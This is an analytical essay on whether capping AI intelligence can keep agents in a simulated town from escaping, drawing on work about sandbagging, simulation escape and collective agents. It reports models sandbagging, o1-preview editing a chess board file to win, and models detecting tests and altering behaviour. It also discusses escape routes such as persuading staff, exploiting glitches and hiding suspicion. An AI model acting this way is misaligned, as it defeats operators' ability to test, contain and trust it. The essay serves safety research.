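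In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to viewing the model as an imitator. Someone who writes down two prime numbers and their product only has to multiply. If the product comes first in the text, a model predicting the rest has to factor it, which is much harder. Prediction can therefore require more ability than any of the writers had, and there is no reason for the model to think as they did. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in a reply, but said this left open whether a model does its most useful thinking while working out what a human would say, or through the human reasoning it predicts. The difference matters for caps because a limit written into a character may not restrict thinking that happens outside any character.

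Products such as Claude are a more complicated case, because developers train them further after the prediction stage. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that this training mostly refines one character, the Assistant. It gives the example of a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may want the character to be wrong, may not know the right temperature, or may be using the digits to send readers a coded message. The coded message serves a purpose outside the story, so making the character less intelligent does not stop it.

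It is not settled whether trained models have such purposes. One extreme view is that the model is an alien agent wearing the character as a mask. The opposite view is that it runs the character as neutrally as an operating system runs a program. Marks, Lindsey and Olah describe a test whose results fit neither view neatly. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tossed a coin. Heads meant a task that the Assistant likes, a probability puzzle about dice, and tails meant one it dislikes, planning to poison a city's water. Although the model was writing the user's words rather than the Assistant's, it continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, the same model before its further training typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds. If the Assistant's preferences can affect a coin toss in a user's message, they can presumably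 also affect what a simulated baker does.

Researchers have also used automated search to find strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Marks, Lindsey and Olah think these strings disrupt the model's portrayal of the character, and compare this to getting a story's author drunk. A profile that makes the baker honest and dim does little to protect against such an attack.

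### Asking for no more than people can do

If a model is a predictor, its prompt is evidence about what sort of text comes next. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) warn in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a request for brilliant research may therefore lead the model to predict what a powerful AI would write, and that AI may be hostile. They compare this to asking for an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the most likely source of such a game was a pair of great human players, but in 2022 it was almost certainly a computer. The model doesn't have to be superintelligent for this to be dangerous, since nobody should trust even a human researcher who was trying hard to do what a malign superintelligence would do.

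Bayes' rule shows when the problem starts. Let q be the probability, in the model's estimation, that a hostile superintelligence already exists, and let h be the probability that the requested work would appear if none did. Hubinger and colleagues assume that such an AI could fake almost any evidence, so the work is nearly certain to appear if the AI exists and wants it to. The probability that the AI is behind the work is then

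q / (q + (1 − q)h)

With an illustrative q of 0.001, the probability is about 1% if the town's chemist has to produce something that people would manage one time in ten, and about 99% if they would manage it one time in 100,000. It passes 50% roughly where h falls below q. The operators can describe a world in which advanced AI is unlikely, such as one recovering from a nuclear war, but that can't lower the probability below q, because an AI that already exists could have faked the description too.

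One remedy Hubinger and colleagues discuss is to ask the model for less. Cautious operators would request only what a typical person could produce. With careful prompts, they might request the best work that any conceivable group of people could do. They should never ask for more than the model can produce, since that adds risk without improving the result. To find this limit, they can try a series of increasingly improbable requests and stop when the results no longer improve.

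This suits the baker, whose remarks are ordinary. It helps much less with a town meant to invent what people haven't been able to, and Hubinger and colleagues concede that careful prompting can't safely produce work beyond the abilities of any conceivable human society. The safe limit is also hard to locate, because it depends on the model's value of q rather than the operators'. It changes as AI does more good research, because a model trained on the newest text then has more reason to attribute a good result to an AI, as happened with chess.

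The risk grows with the number of requests. If each request independently has a probability p of making the model predict what a hostile AI would write, the operators should expect the first case after about 1/p requests. If p is one in a million, a town of 1,000 residents who each make ten decisions a day would reach that number of requests in 100 days. Hubinger and colleagues note that the risk need not accumulate like this if the requests are so similar that the model treats them all the same.

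Nearly three years later, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger reported that models trained purely to predict had remained predictors as they grew substantially. Hubinger lowered the estimated chance that this stage of training alone would produce a catastrophically misaligned model from 5–10% to 1–5%. But a related argument still applied to later training by trial and reward, which favours whichever characters do best. Such training does not select a superintelligent character while the model is too weak to play it well, but may start to select it as the model gets stronger, including versions that hide their aims well.

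No superintelligence wrote any of the training text, so the model's idea of one may be little more than a character who sounds clever without being so. I expect this fair objection to become less reassuring as models improve. The formula above is also least reliable for the models a town would use, because heavy reward training makes them less like pure predictors.

### What a low score shows

Operators who define a cap as a test score need to know whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than one can. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites earlier findings that leading models can sandbag selectively when told to, and tests a method that neuropsychologists use on patients who may be faking. Guessing on 100 four-option questions gives 25 right answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. A score of 10 is more than three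 standard deviations below that average, so whoever gets it almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

When told to do badly, the small models in the study favoured particular positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes the same pattern in Llama-3-8B. If the right answers are evenly spread across four positions, a model that always picks the second option scores 25%, the same score expected from random guessing.

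Inspecting a model's internal activity is not yet reliable either. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews experiments on "password-locked" models, which researchers build to suppress an ability under controlled conditions. It also reports that probes, which try to detect deception from internal activity, vary in performance from model to model and transfer poorly between kinds of deception.

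*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Marks, Cundy, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic contest. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team questioned the models, examined their internals and trained them further, but couldn't reliably identify the underperforming ones. Prompts didn't reliably bring out the hidden abilities either. Further training did, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore full performance.

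By contrast, the filtered models described earlier resisted long retraining on the missing material. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so they aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests a check. Operators can retrain a copy of the town's model on a few correct answers and test it again. If the score jumps, the model probably already had the ability, or very nearly had it.

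That check sometimes raised the scores of honest models in the auditing game too, so a higher score is poor evidence that a model was sandbagging. This matters less for setting a cap, because an ability that one example can bring out is readily available to the host model, whether or not the model was hiding it.

### What each cap can secure

Limiting the character can produce the intended behaviour inside the story, which may be enough for a game. With a well-tested prompt, and software that withholds what the baker couldn't have seen, the baker will usually talk and act like someone who knows no chemistry.

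Only limiting the model's own intelligence protects against a hostile string of text, an edited profile, or a thief who copies the weights and retrains them. It is also the only protection against any aims the model may have outside the story. The operators therefore have to compare the containment threshold with the most the model can do without its profile and after retraining. They can compare the purpose threshold with what the characters can do.

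A simple model can sometimes run a town of simple people. But when the residents have to make the mistakes that real people make, the model has to be good enough to predict those mistakes, so simulating a limited person more realistically may require a more capable model.

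## The argument that limited agents cannot get out

Suppose the operators limit the model itself, so that nothing on the host is more capable than the residents. The argument that the town is then safe has four premises.

1. To escape, an agent must find a flaw in the simulation or a helper outside it.
2. This takes a capability of at least X, the containment threshold.
3. The cap keeps every agent below X.
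4. The designers know X well enough to set the cap.

If the first three are true, escape is unlikely. The fourth gives the operators their reason for believing the third.

### A world for minds up to X

Cannell published an early and unusually exact version of the argument in 2010, twelve years before the simbox, in a LessWrong post titled *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*. Cannell proposed raising a community of AIs that believed they were human, inside a "mind prison". A mind prison is a simulated universe so detailed and consistent that minds with intelligence up to X, on some admittedly rough scale, are "incredibly unlikely to formulate correct world-beliefs about the outside world". Cannell added that an agent needs such beliefs to escape.

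The containment threshold is the most intelligent mind that can be kept from escaping the simulation. It is the same as Cannell's X, the most intelligent mind that can be kept from realizing it is in a simulation, only if agents cannot escape without first realizing this.

Several readers objected to the plan. One expected the AI to persuade its creators to release it, because people are a security weakness. Cannell replied that an AI that didn't believe it had creators wouldn't try. Another compared the designers to ten-year-olds trying to fool a brilliant adult manipulator. Cannell answered that boxing an AI that knows about its keepers is a different problem, because the inhabitants of a mind prison would not know they were in a box. The designers would put information in once, when they built the world, and afterwards only take it out.

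A third reader objected to the claim in parentheses, arguing that nobody knows what a superintelligence would have to know to escape. In *The Truman Show*, a film Cannell had mentioned as a comparison, a man who unknowingly lives on a television set merely notices that something is wrong and keeps testing it until the illusion collapses.

Cannell replied that some worlds could contain any mind, however intelligent. He argued that even AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power, could not escape from a universe consisting of the game Pac-Man. Simple rules explain everything that happens in that universe. Infinitely many complicated explanations also fit the facts, including one in which apes evolve, build computers and write Pac-Man, but a good reasoner has no grounds for choosing that one.

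This argument works only for a flawless world. AIXI initially treats a hypothesis that takes d more bits to describe as 2ᵈ times less likely. If the simple rules and the hypothesis that includes programmers predict the same dots and ghosts, no amount of play changes that ratio. But suppose the game occasionally glitches, and each glitch is 2ᵇ times more likely if there are programmers. The two hypotheses then become equally likely after d/b glitches. If d is 1,000 and b is 10, that takes 100 glitches. One of Cannell's critics pointed out that a human player's habits could supply the same kind of evidence. A less able reasoner might see all 100 glitches without ever thinking of programmers, and a cap on intelligence relies on that failure.

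Yampolskiy (2022), in *Hacking the Simulation*, quotes a 1988 story by Hans Moravec in which glitches in a simulation allow its inhabitants to escape. Intelligent beings evolve in the Game of Life on an overheating computer, where memory faults occasionally break the rules of their universe. By recording the faults, they work out part of the computer's layout, decode some of its operator's language and spell out a message on the screen. The operator is charmed and helps them get out.

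In the 2010 thread, another critic said that the inhabitants would find any flaw. Video game players who reach the edge of the map know that it is a game and move on, but people who think the map is their world will build microscopes and telescopes. Cannell answered that the computer has to calculate only as much detail as an observer can take in, and that a look through a microscope takes in no more than any other look. Cannell also asked the critics how they knew that they weren't in a simulation themselves. If our universe is a simulation, then a world as consistent as ours can contain minds like ours, but that gives operators little reason to expect the same of a much less consistent town.

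### Getting out without finding anything

The first premise, that an agent must find a flaw or a helper, does not cover agents that somebody else removes. Yampolskiy suggests a student project that would copy the code controlling a Koopa, a turtle-like enemy in the Mario games, into a turtle-shaped robot. The Koopa would then act in the real world without finding a flaw or a helper, or wanting anything. A sympathetic employee could likewise copy a resident of the town to an outside machine, and no limit on the resident's intelligence would make this harder.

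People may also help the agents get out without knowing it. Yampolskiy quotes an anonymous story from 2014 in which simulated people send designs for an advanced printer to academics and business leaders outside the simulation. The recipients think the designs are gifts from a reclusive inventor and build the machines, which then print soldiers. The printers are fantasy, but a simulated town meant to produce inventions could affect the outside world in the same way, because the staff who run it intend to build what the residents design.

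Yampolskiy thinks that outside help is the easiest way out of a simulation, but he sees three obstacles for humans who might be in one. We know nothing about social life outside, have no device for communicating with anyone there, and probably don't know the language. None of these obstacles applies to the residents of a town run on language models. The model has learned about the staff's society from its training text, the staff read the residents' conversations, and the residents write in a language the staff can read.

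The premise is easier to defend if it is only that a flaw or a helper must exist. But then it no longer leads to the second premise, because an agent needs no particular capability to benefit from a flaw or helper that somebody else has found.

### The genius in the village

Cannell's later essay, *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, argues that knowledge matters more than talent for agents that have to find their own way out. Cannell gives the example of someone as gifted as Einstein or John von Neumann growing up in a village around 400 BCE. That person would at best become a Pythagoras or a Plato, and more likely a farmer. Either way, Cannell puts the risk of escape at almost zero. In a footnote, Cannell acknowledges that Plato vaguely anticipated the idea of a simulated world and that some Gnostics, members of early religious movements, believed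 something similar, but still considers them billions of lifetimes away from being a containment risk.

Cannell also compares the simbox with the sandboxes used in computer security. Those have to hold malicious programs designed to get out, which leads to an arms race. The builders of a simbox design the inhabitants as well as the world, so nobody is working against them. This advantage probably raises X, since an agent that isn't looking for a way out will miss many that it could have found.

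The village example makes it plausible that talent alone doesn't lead to computer science within one lifetime, but it is weaker evidence about escape. As far as anyone knows, the physics of ancient Greece had no bugs that a farmer could find by accident, whereas a simulated village runs on software that people wrote, which probably does have bugs. The starting date matters too. Humanity took more than 2,300 years to get from Plato to the electronic computer, but less than 50 from 1900. A town of 1,000 people would progress more slowly, but if it starts with the technology of 1900 and runs for a century, its operators can't rely on the residents' ignorance to the same extent.

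### Signs that a world is simulated

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that anyone could keep a powerful AI confused about what kind of world it is in. In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they respond to a related plan to train an AI in a small simulation, move it to a larger one and repeat the process. The plan's supporters hope that the AI will still suspect it is in a simulation when it reaches the real world, and will therefore behave.

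Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI would recognise reality by several signs. Reality is large enough to explain how the AI came to exist, and it contains far more computing resources than the AI needs to run. Its laws are simple, unlike those of a video game with an AI attached. It also responds in ways that would be very hard to fake. If the AI made superhumanly clever trades on a stock market, a billion trades by human-level minds might follow within a day. The operators could easily invent a billion stupid trades, but they couldn't invent a convincing human reaction to trades cleverer than any they could make.

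An inhabitant could apply the same tests in reverse. A resident of the hypothetical town might notice that nothing in it could produce a mind, and that its laws are surprisingly detailed about wallets and opening hours. A more capable resident has more ways to check its surroundings, so the operators have more inconsistencies to hide.

But an observer who finds something unexplained will suspect a simulation only if they can imagine one. For most of history, people had no idea how a brain could produce a mind, and they generally believed in souls and gods and did not try to break out of the universe. A simulated religion or a magical account of creation might satisfy a human-level resident as well.

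The two sides are describing very different agents. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI with superhuman intelligence that could take control of the world. Cannell describes a roughly human-level mind with limited computing power and one lifetime of experience, and makes an exception for a superintelligence with vast computing power. Both sides could therefore be right. If so, the level of intelligence at which an agent sees through a simulation lies somewhere between a village genius and an AI that could defeat humanity, which is far too wide a range for setting a cap.

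*That Alien Message*, a story Yudkowsky published in 2008, belongs at the upper end of this range. Its point is that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. Enough cryptographers and physicists might be able to work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from a frame or two of an alien film. In the story, humanity is simulated and decodes a message from slower and less intelligent beings outside. At the end, in the passage that Yampolskiy quotes, people prepare their escape for half a billion years while three days pass outside, so they live about 60 billion times as fast as their keepers. The town's residents would have only a 1,200-fold speed advantage, so little in the story applies to them. Cannell also pointed out in 2010 that the plot depends on the outsiders announcing themselves, which the designers of a mind prison would never do.

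Current language models fit neither description, because they start with knowledge that the village genius lacks. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the evaluator METR's finding that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. In *AI pulls back the curtain*, Nadeau describes cases in which models noticed that an input was fake, combined this with facts about themselves, and concluded that somebody was testing how they would act if connected to the real world. Nadeau adds that a person would probably find these fakes obvious too, so the cases are partly evidence of poor test design. A better-made town might fool the same models for longer, but its operators still shouldn't base their safety case on the residents never suspecting anything.

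An agent that realizes it is in a simulation still needs a way out, and it may also hide what it knows. One reader of Cannell's 2010 post warned against trying to hack out of our own universe, in case its owners deleted us. Others joked that it was sensible to look innocent. If the town's residents reason this way, the operators will see no sign of suspicion and may conclude that there is none.

### Exploits without understanding

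An agent can exploit a flaw without understanding the outside world, or even its own. Some of the clearest examples come from digital evolution, in which a computer copies programs with random changes, keeps those that score best and repeats the process. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, describes a case in which programs competed at a form of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. An evolved program with no concept of memory or of an opponent began playing very distant squares, which made its opponents run out of memory and crash, so it won by default.

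Also in 2018, Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter described an evolved player of the arcade game Qbert. After finishing the first level, it hopped around apparently at random and began to receive enormous numbers of points, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

A newer case did involve an understanding of computer files. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave several language models access to a computer and told them to beat a powerful chess program. Some of them, including OpenAI's o1-preview, sometimes edited the file that stored the position of the pieces instead of playing on.

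None of these programs escaped, since none affected anything outside the machines the researchers provided. But they show that Cannell's parenthetical claim is false as a general rule about exploiting flaws. How much this matters for the town depends on how its residents search.

Suppose that a flaw opens only after one exact sequence of k actions, and that residents choose at random from the 19 actions available in the simulated district of Pokhara. The chance of hitting the sequence on any one try is 1 in 19ᵏ. At ten decisions a day each, 1,000 residents make 365 million decisions in 100 years. They would hit a given six-step sequence about eight times. Their chance of hitting a given sequence at all would be roughly one in three with seven steps and about 1 in 17,000 with ten.

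Training can make the search much shorter. If every correct step raises an agent's score, the agent can find the steps one at a time, so ten steps take about 190 tries on average instead of the six trillion needed for a blind search. This is why programs that are evolved or trained by trial and reward find so many bugs. Operators can avoid much of the danger by never training residents on rewards they earn in the town, although residents with memories will still repeat whatever happens to benefit them.

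### What Mario can do and what Mario can discover

Yampolskiy gives a more elaborate example from Super Mario World, a 1990 console game. In 2016 a player known as SethBling used ordinary controllers and precise movements of Mario, the game's hero, to write the code for a different game into memory by hand. It took under an hour. The next year SethBling and Cooper Harasyn added a memory-editing tool that they could store in a save file. Yampolskiy concludes that a sufficiently intelligent Mario could have found and used the exploit from inside the game, provided that Mario's own actions change the same memory as the player's button presses.

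This combines two tasks that need very different abilities. To carry out the exploit, Mario would have to follow a list of moves, some of them accurate to a single pixel. He wouldn't need to know why they worked, and players had already performed similar feats by having a computer feed recorded button presses to the console. Discovering the list is much harder, and the people who did it had the advantage of studying the game from outside. Yampolskiy also mentions researchers who examined an old games console with the standard methods of experimental science and learned very little about how it worked, and Mario would be in a worse position than they were.

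The second premise therefore needs two thresholds, a high one for discovering an exploit and a low one for carrying it out. A cap on intelligence might keep every resident of the town well below the first but still above the second. If a working list of actions reaches the town through the model's training text, a visitor or a careless member of staff, the residents need only be able to follow it. Limits on intelligence mainly protect against discovery, while isolating the town from outside information keeps such instructions out.

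Yampolskiy prints part of the Mario list beside an ancient magic spell, and the two read alike. This suggests a problem for the magic in Cannell's simbox. Inhabitants who know that odd sequences of words and gestures can have powerful effects will try many of them, and trying many odd sequences is a good way to find bugs.

The Mario exploit changed only the game and the console, because an old console isn't connected to anything. The same kind of flaw in the town would allow an escape only if the host were connected to the outside or the staff acted on what it produced.

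### Keeping every resident below X

Even if operators can prevent resource caps from drifting and filtered knowledge from returning, the third premise requires the cap to hold for every agent. Suppose the residents' ability at some critical skill follows a bell curve. To keep the chance that any of 1,000 residents exceeds X below 1%, each one's chance must be below about 1 in 100,000. The average must then be about 4.3 standard deviations below X. On an IQ scale, where one standard deviation is 15 points, that gap is about 64 points. The gap in points shrinks if the residents all run on the same model and differ little. But a model's performance also varies from one attempt to the next, and each resident makes a great many attempts over a century.

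Residents might also build something more intelligent than themselves. In *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, Cannell proposed changing the history and science of the simulated world to make AI harder for its residents to develop. The designers could divide the work between two worlds, with brain research in one where computers lag far behind and computer research in another where brains seem far more powerful than ours. Cannell admitted that taking these changes too far would make the residents less useful for developing faster computers, one purpose of the scheme.

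One reader proposed keeping the inhabitants "dumb", meaning at or below human level. The reader later explained that they could all be as intelligent as Einstein but not as intelligent as Skynet, the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films. Cannell saw no need for a cap, because intelligent people don't generally conclude that they are in a simulation and try to break out. The reader's rule is reasonable, but it doesn't specify anything the designers could measure. It also limits each mind separately, and many minds working together may be able to do what none could do alone.

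### A threshold that moves

Yampolskiy argues that either AI containment is possible or humans, with help from AI, could escape from any simulation we are in. This treats containment as all or nothing, but a simulation may hold a mediocre programmer indefinitely and a brilliant one only briefly. The fourth premise, that the designers know X, therefore requires them to know the level of intelligence at which agents become able to escape.

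If a world has n ways out, and the least capability needed to use each is x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, then

X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Suppose that on some scale the easiest software flaw takes 90 points of ability to exploit, while persuading the night-shift supervisor takes 40. X is then 40, and repairing the software flaw doesn't change it. If the operators then connect the town to an outside news service with a flaw that takes 25 points to exploit, X falls to 25. X can also fall if a persuadable new employee joins the staff or someone publishes a weakness in the software. A cap that was safe can therefore become too high even if no resident has changed.

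This formula uses a single scale, which oversimplifies X. Persuasion and programming are different skills, so each way out needs its own limit.

Security also depends on what a simulation is for. Yampolskiy expects a world built to contain or evaluate dangerous agents to have several layers of protection, and one built purely for entertainment to have few. Scientific and commercial simulations would probably also be less secure than those built for containment. X therefore tends to be low in games, where the purpose threshold, Y, is low too. A game studio can't assume its world is safe just because its characters don't have to be very intelligent.

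In *Crystal Nights*, a 2008 story by Greg Egan that Yampolskiy also quotes, an owner lowers the threshold on purpose. He connects his simulated people to laboratory equipment so they can experiment on real matter, and he refuses to slow their world down, although his six atomic physicists can't keep up with thousands of simulated ones. His control software guards the data link he expects them to escape through. The simulated people instead use the equipment to create a small universe of their own and take the computer with them. The physics is invented, but the owner makes two ordinary mistakes. He adds a connection without reconsidering what the inhabitants can now do, and he guards only the escape route he expected.

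Operators can learn a little about X by testing. If they run a town 300 times and nobody escapes, they can be 95% confident that the chance of escape per run is below about 1%. That figure applies only to the same agents, software, connections and staff, so it doesn't cover even slightly more capable residents. Operators would also have seen no escapes if a resident was waiting for a better opportunity.

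Human testers can provide an upper limit on X. The operators could give a security expert only a resident's view of the town and a resident's list of actions, and ask the expert to get out. If the expert succeeds, X is no higher than the expert's ability, and the operators learn this without letting an agent escape. If the expert fails, they know only that one person didn't find a way out in the time available.

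## Many limited agents acting together

If a security expert fails to get out of the town in a week, the operators learn little about what 1,000 residents might find in 100 years. A cap applies to each resident separately, but together the residents can make far more attempts than any one of them, pool their skills and keep what earlier generations learned.

### What a cap on each agent leaves open

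Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, in definitions that Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system across many very general fields. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, adds that a collective is especially good at work that can be split into parts and done in parallel. It improves when it gains members or organises them better. Neither change makes any member more intelligent, so testing simulated agents individually would miss both.

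Running agents faster multiplies the amount of work a large group can do. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes Bostrom, who imagined a simulated human brain running a million times faster than a biological one and doing a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The town runs only 1,200 times faster than real time, but it has 1,000 residents. While the staff wait a month for the results, the residents live through a combined 100,000 years. By comparison, five engineers who spent two years writing the town's software would have put in a combined ten years.

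The town still isn't a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because humanity as a whole has far more people. But to escape, the residents only have to find something that a small team of builders overlooked.

### One chance in 10,000

Suppose the cap leaves each resident with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of finding a serious flaw in the simulation, and that each resident's chance is independent of everyone else's. One resident living for one year is an agent-year. Over N agent-years, the probability that somebody finds a flaw is

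1 − (1 − 0.0001)ᴺ

Over the town's 100,000 agent-years, the chance of at least one discovery is about 99.995%, and the average number of discoveries is ten. A single resident would have a 0.5% chance in 50 years, so the same cap would look safe in almost any test of an individual.

The risk passes 50% after about 6,930 agent-years, which the town reaches in its seventh year, a little over two days into the staff's month. To keep the risk below 1% for the whole century, the operators would have to cut each resident's yearly chance by a factor of 1,000, to about 1 in 10 million. The containment threshold therefore falls as the population grows or the simulation runs longer.

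Nobody has measured this yearly chance for a real simulation, so 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration. For anything to escape, a resident who finds a flaw must also use it.

### Copies that fail together

The calculation treats the residents as 1,000 independent searchers. If they all run on one model, they will tend to notice and overlook the same things. In the extreme case, they all try exactly the same things, and the town searches no better than one resident. The table gives the risk over 100 years when the population is equivalent to fewer independent searchers.

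| Independent searchers | Effective agent-years | Chance that somebody finds a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 99.995% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 63% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 1% |

Residents with different jobs, memories and surroundings won't behave identically even if they run on the same model, so a real town would probably fall between the extremes.

Copies of the same model also succeed together. Suppose that only 1 model in 100 can spot the flaw, and that each resident running on that model has a 1% chance per year of spotting it. Residents running on any other model have no chance. The average chance per resident is still 1 in 10,000, but the town's risk is now about 1%, the chance that the operators picked a model that can spot the flaw. If they did, they should expect about 1,000 discoveries per year instead of ten.

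If the cap makes the flaw strictly undiscoverable, the yearly chance is zero. The formula gives zero for any N, so a larger population or a longer run adds no risk. But it is hard to know that the chance is zero and not merely small. Suppose the operators are 95% confident that no resident can find the flaw, and that the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000 if they are wrong. The overall risk is then about 5%, nearly all of it from their uncertainty. Removing an action can justify more confidence than limiting thought does. If no available action affects a faulty file, directly or indirectly, the residents can't trigger the fault however long they think.

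The chance must also be zero for residents who work together, which the operators can't establish by testing them one at a time.

### Skills and discoveries that add up

Suppose an escape takes three unrelated skills, and each resident has a 1% chance of having each skill. Any given resident then has a one-in-a-million chance of having all three, and the chance that the town contains such a person is about 0.1%. But the chance that all three skills exist somewhere in the town is about 99.99%. If the residents who have them can find one another and cooperate, the rarity of residents with all three skills offers almost no protection.

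Knowledge that outlives its discoverer has a similar effect. Suppose an exploit depends on ten discoveries in a fixed order, and that a resident who knows all the earlier ones has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of making the next. A resident working alone for 50 years will probably make none. If every discovery goes into the town library, 1,000 residents will make about one a year and finish the series in roughly a decade. They don't have to be looking for an exploit, since each discovery may be useful for ordinary reasons.

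### Groups of weaker models against stronger ones

These examples depend on agents cooperating well, which language models often fail to do. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *Diversity over Scale*, tested a method that imitates a shared library. They had five open models from different developers, with 8 to 12 billion parameters each, work together on 22 machine-learning competitions. In each of 200 rounds, every model received the best program so far, its author's notes and a log of recent crashes. Each model then wrote a new version, and the best of these replaced the old program if it scored higher.

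The group removed 38.1% of the starting program's error on average. Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, removed 12.4% on its own, and a Qwen model with 122 billion removed 41.4%. Another member's program was the basis for 59% of the group's improvements.

This result is less impressive than it looks. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was a weak opponent, since it did no better in these tests than the 8-billion-parameter Llama in the group. The group also wrote 1,000 programs per competition, while each model alone wrote 200. The group won 13 of 20 comparisons with its own best member, which is not a statistically significant margin.

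Another of their tasks is more worrying for anyone who relies on individual caps. The models had to speed up code for a simulated processor. None of the five small models alone reduced the running time by even 0.01%. Together, they reduced it by 11.1% when the feedback indicated only that a program was wrong, and by 8.3% when it also identified the first failed check. Operators who had tested each model separately would have concluded that none of them could do the job. The group's extra attempts may account for part of the difference, but a town of agents would also have more attempts than a single agent.

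*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) also found that a group of smaller models, with one acting as judge, beat the strongest single model by 5.81 percentage points on 541 prompts that test how precisely a model follows instructions. The group used more tokens than a single large model. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), programs trained to combine several models' forecasts were more accurate than any one of the models, but language models still did substantially worse than a prediction market.

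Other experiments found that teams did no better than single agents, or did worse. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with teams that had the same number of reasoning tokens. With models from three families, a single agent matched or beat all five kinds of team on two sets of questions that take several steps to answer, except when it had considerable trouble using the information in its prompt. Many of the gains reported for teams in other studies may therefore come from using more computation.

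In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team design, also with matched budgets. On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results ranged from 80.8% better on financial analysis to 70.0% worse on planning tasks in Minecraft. Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings. Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order, and the teams used up their budgets assigning and discussing them. Teams tended to lose their advantage on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The largest teams had only nine agents, and doubling a team's size roughly tripled the number of turns it took.

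Matched budgets are less relevant to the town than to a company deciding how to spend its money, because every additional resident brings additional computing. Most of these tasks also require the group to settle on one good answer, whereas a search for flaws needs only one member to succeed. The search therefore depends on how much the members can do between them. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) found that small programming models often solve different problems from one another. One model with 6 billion parameters fixed 26 bugs that no other small model in the test could fix, although larger models tended to solve more problems overall. The search for flaws is also easy to divide, since each resident can try a different part of the world.

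The evidence most favourable to a cap comes from teams of copies of one weak model, which is what many capped towns would contain. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that adding agents consistently failed to help models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It helped models about ten times larger at first, but their accuracy on reasoning tasks fell sharply once the team grew past its best size. A cap may therefore weaken cooperation as well as individual thought. The kernel result shows that operators can't rely on this effect if they mix models from different developers.

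### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a much larger group of about 10,000 agents, which proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down. The fluid's speed can grow without limit even when it starts at rest and the force on it is smooth. OpenAI divided the agents into groups and told some to try to prove that this never happens and others to try to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents had already settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, so OpenAI gave that result to the agents working on the main problem. It also used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The agents found the proof after 88 hours and 2.7 million messages.

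If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, they put in about 100 agent-years, a thousandth of the town's total. But they were not capped, and ran on an internal model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also reported no comparable attempt by a single agent with the same computing budget. The result therefore can't show how much working as a group added to the agents' individual abilities, or what 10,000 weak agents could do.

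The agents also had help that the town's residents might lack. People at OpenAI chose the problem, moved agents onto it and arranged the exchange of ideas, whereas residents of an ordinary simulated town would have to organise a comparable search themselves. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the work relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. An OpenAI researcher put the computing cost at several million dollars.

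### General intelligence as a patchwork

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AGI may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. They call this a patchwork AGI. Their example is a financial report that no single agent can produce. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, another runs code to analyse the trends, and a coordinator divides the work and writes the summary.

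Tomašev and colleagues expect cost to encourage networks of specialized agents, because a cheap specialist is good enough for most tasks. A better coordinator could then suddenly make the whole network more capable without changing its members, and people might not notice straight away. The network might also hire people for skills it lacked. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general intelligence. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which takes up the hypothesis that general intelligence could emerge from such a network, describes a gap between verifying that each agent is safe and assuring that the whole system is.

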